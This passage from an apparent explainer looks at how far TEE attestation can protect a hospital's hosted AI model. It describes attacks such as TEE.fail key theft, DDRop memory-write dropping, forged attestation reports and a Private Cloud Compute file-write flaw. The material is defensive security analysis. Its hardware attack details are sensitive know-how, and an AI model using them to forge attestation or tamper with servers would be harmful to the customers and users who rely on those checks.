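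Finished services leave the customer with less to do. Apple has Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Phala sells attested access to models, and Meta's WhatsApp has its own attested AI service. Customers still have to ask what the attestation covers. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post critical of Apple, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings about the WhatsApp service "high" severity. In each case, a server could pass attestation even though its measurement was incomplete.

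### What attestation catches

The table shows how attestation applies to the main ways of tampering, assuming the TEE works as designed and the hospital's software checks every report.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the inference server program | The measurement changes and the hospital refuses to connect |
| Someone replaces the model file | The same, if the measurement includes the file |
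| An employee edits the system prompt or settings | The same, if the measurement includes them |
| A cloud administrator tries to edit memory from the host | The TEE blocks the edit |
| Another customer on the same host tries to edit memory | The TEE blocks the edit |
| An intruder exploits a flaw in the attested software | The measurement stays the same and the attack can succeed |
| The publisher approves a model that is already malicious | The measurement matches and the model runs |

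Attestation could have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect within minutes, but only if the measurement included the weights. Customers' software could then have stopped sending requests.

Eclypsium's attack could edit the loaded weights from a hijacked network card, but this should also fail if the weights are in protected memory. A TEE would not stop a malicious library like Stealthium's, and if the library was in the approved software from the start, the expected measurement would include it.

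### When the attested software has a flaw

Suppose an intruder took over a vulnerable Triton server inside a TEE an hour after it started. Attestation reports that only repeated the measurement from startup would not reveal the break-in, even if a new one were issued every minute.

Attestation can at least show that an operator has installed a fix. Once NVIDIA released Triton 25.07, the hospital could have approved only that version's measurement and refused to use servers running older versions.

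A researcher found a flaw of this kind in PCC. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that a malicious software package could leave files on a node during the node's startup. One such file made the node send its logs to the researcher's server. The logs included prompt lengths and response times.

The attested software was all genuine, but attestation didn't cover files on the writable part of the disk, and some of those files controlled how the software behaved. A modified node could therefore look identical to a clean one. System prompts and settings need to be measured too, because a server that reads them from an unmeasured file can give false answers and still produce a valid attestation report.

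The researcher tested the flaw only in Apple's research environment, not on live servers, and did not demonstrate changed answers. Apple paid a $150,000 reward. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists PCC release 5E290.3 as the fix. Because Apple publishes the software and lets outsiders run it, the researcher could find the flaw without breaking into anything.

### TEE.fail: stealing the signing key

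The check also depends on the secrecy of the key that signs the reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracts such keys. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device uses ordinary electronic parts costing less than $1,000 and works with DDR5, the memory in current servers.

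The recorded data is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who records enough traffic can learn which encrypted values stand for which data, and eventually work out a key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* identifies deterministic encryption as the root cause of TEE.fail and two earlier physical attacks.

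The attacker needs physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek reports, and control of its operating system. A dishonest data-centre operator has both.

An attacker with a stolen key can sign any report. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An attacker could just as easily insert the measurement the hospital expects. The patients' questions would then go to an unprotected machine, whose owner could read them and run any model.

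TEE.fail only reads memory on the server it targets, but it still seriously threatens the integrity of answers because the forged report can come from a different machine. After stealing the key, the attacker can remove the interposer, and an inspection of the server would find nothing.

The attack also affected GPU attestation. The researchers used keys stolen from the main processor, not the GPU, to pass the check for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running work on an unprotected GPU. The customer relies on the main processor's report to show that a protected virtual machine is using the GPU. If that report is false, even a genuine report from the GPU proves little.

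### DDRop: replaying old data

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the old data stays in place. The processor decrypts that data correctly and treats it as new. The parts cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten.

The attack is possible because the memory encryption in TDX, SEV-SNP and Scalable SGX, the version of SGX for large servers, lacks freshness: the processor can't tell whether data is current. Suppose a block of protected memory holds the words "safe to take" from an earlier answer, and the server overwrites them with "not safe". If the write disappears, the server will read "safe to take" again, with no error. (This example is simplified. The researchers targeted the tables that control access to memory.)

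On TDX, those tables gave the researchers access to other customers' protected memory. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its contents, and restored the original settings, all without changing its attestation status. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement.

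TDX has an optional stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, that protects other customers' virtual machines from this tampering. It doesn't prevent the forged measurement, so the hospital could still connect to an impostor.

An attacker must control the host's software and needs brief physical access once, to insert the board, but can do everything else remotely. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, and that earlier attacks on such systems could only read data. Previous interposers that altered data worked only on older DDR4 memory.

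De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked the main processor's memory, not a GPU. But an attacker could probably also use a virtual machine with a forged measurement to provide false attestation for a GPU, as in TEE.fail.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. In response to earlier research, Intel had already said that interposers, including ones that replay old data, were out of scope. That exclusion seems to cover DDRop, although the researchers reported it to Intel and AMD before publication.

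The companies have technical reasons. Intel can't repair its encryption hardware with a software update, according to the forum post. To guarantee freshness, a processor would have to track the latest version of every block of memory and check it on each read. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that the designers left this out so that TEEs could handle the large memories of cloud servers. Operators also have locks, cameras and staff checks to keep strangers away from their machines.

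This last argument is weak when the customer doesn't trust the operator. Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which controls physical access to the servers and employs the staff. When NVIDIA announced its part in PCC in June 2026, it wrote that "not even the system's builders" could see users' conversations, and it made no exception for someone with an interposer.

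AMD has also made an exception to this boundary. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different physical attack that was equally out of scope, but AMD released updates against it in December 2025 as an additional defence, perhaps because it could fix that one with firmware.

Apple's threat model for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) includes a skilled attacker with physical access to a node. Apple photographs components during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data center. It accepts that someone might still compromise a few nodes, and relies on random routing to keep that attacker from targeting a particular user.

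### Attacks that need only software

Someone who controls the hypervisor can sometimes defeat a TEE without physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that redirects the security processor's memory traffic during startup, so that essential protections are never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation report. This could be as bad for the hospital as DDRop.

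Two AMD notices describe related weaknesses. *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* covers a report that a malicious hypervisor could make a protected machine lose recent changes to its memory, much as DDRop does with hardware. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for another flaw, most of them released in November and December 2025, and gives the minimum security version that a fixed processor should show in its attestation report. The hospital can set its software to reject any server that reports a lower version.

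*Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel also disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026. Customers therefore need to update the minimum versions they accept regularly, because a processor whose report was acceptable in spring may have a known flaw by autumn.

### Whom the customer fears

Attestation is worth having for a hospital that trusts its data-centre operator but fears remote intruders. A remote intruder can't physically insert an interposer. Someone who breaks into the host would also need an unpatched flaw in the TEE to reach the model, and the hospital can refuse to use servers with old firmware. The easier route is probably to exploit a flaw in the inference server itself, which attestation doesn't prevent. The hospital should therefore keep the attested software small, install its updates quickly and make sure the measurement includes the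 weights, the chat template and the system prompt.

A hospital that distrusts the operator gets much less protection. A TEE still stops an ordinary administrator from logging in and editing the weights, and it makes tampering riskier because someone has to open a server and might leave evidence. But an operator willing to do that needs considerable skill and less than $200 in parts, and the DDRop team has published its designs. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention risks from contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that legally compel access.

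The risk is greatest on networks where anyone can rent out a computer, because the owner may keep it at home with unlimited physical access to it. A valid attestation report shows the type of processor and the software, but not who has physical access to the machine. A hospital that has to use an operator it doesn't trust should look for protections like those Apple added on Google Cloud, particularly a list of approved machines and a second vendor's attestation. Running the model on the hospital's own hardware would be safer for its most sensitive questions.
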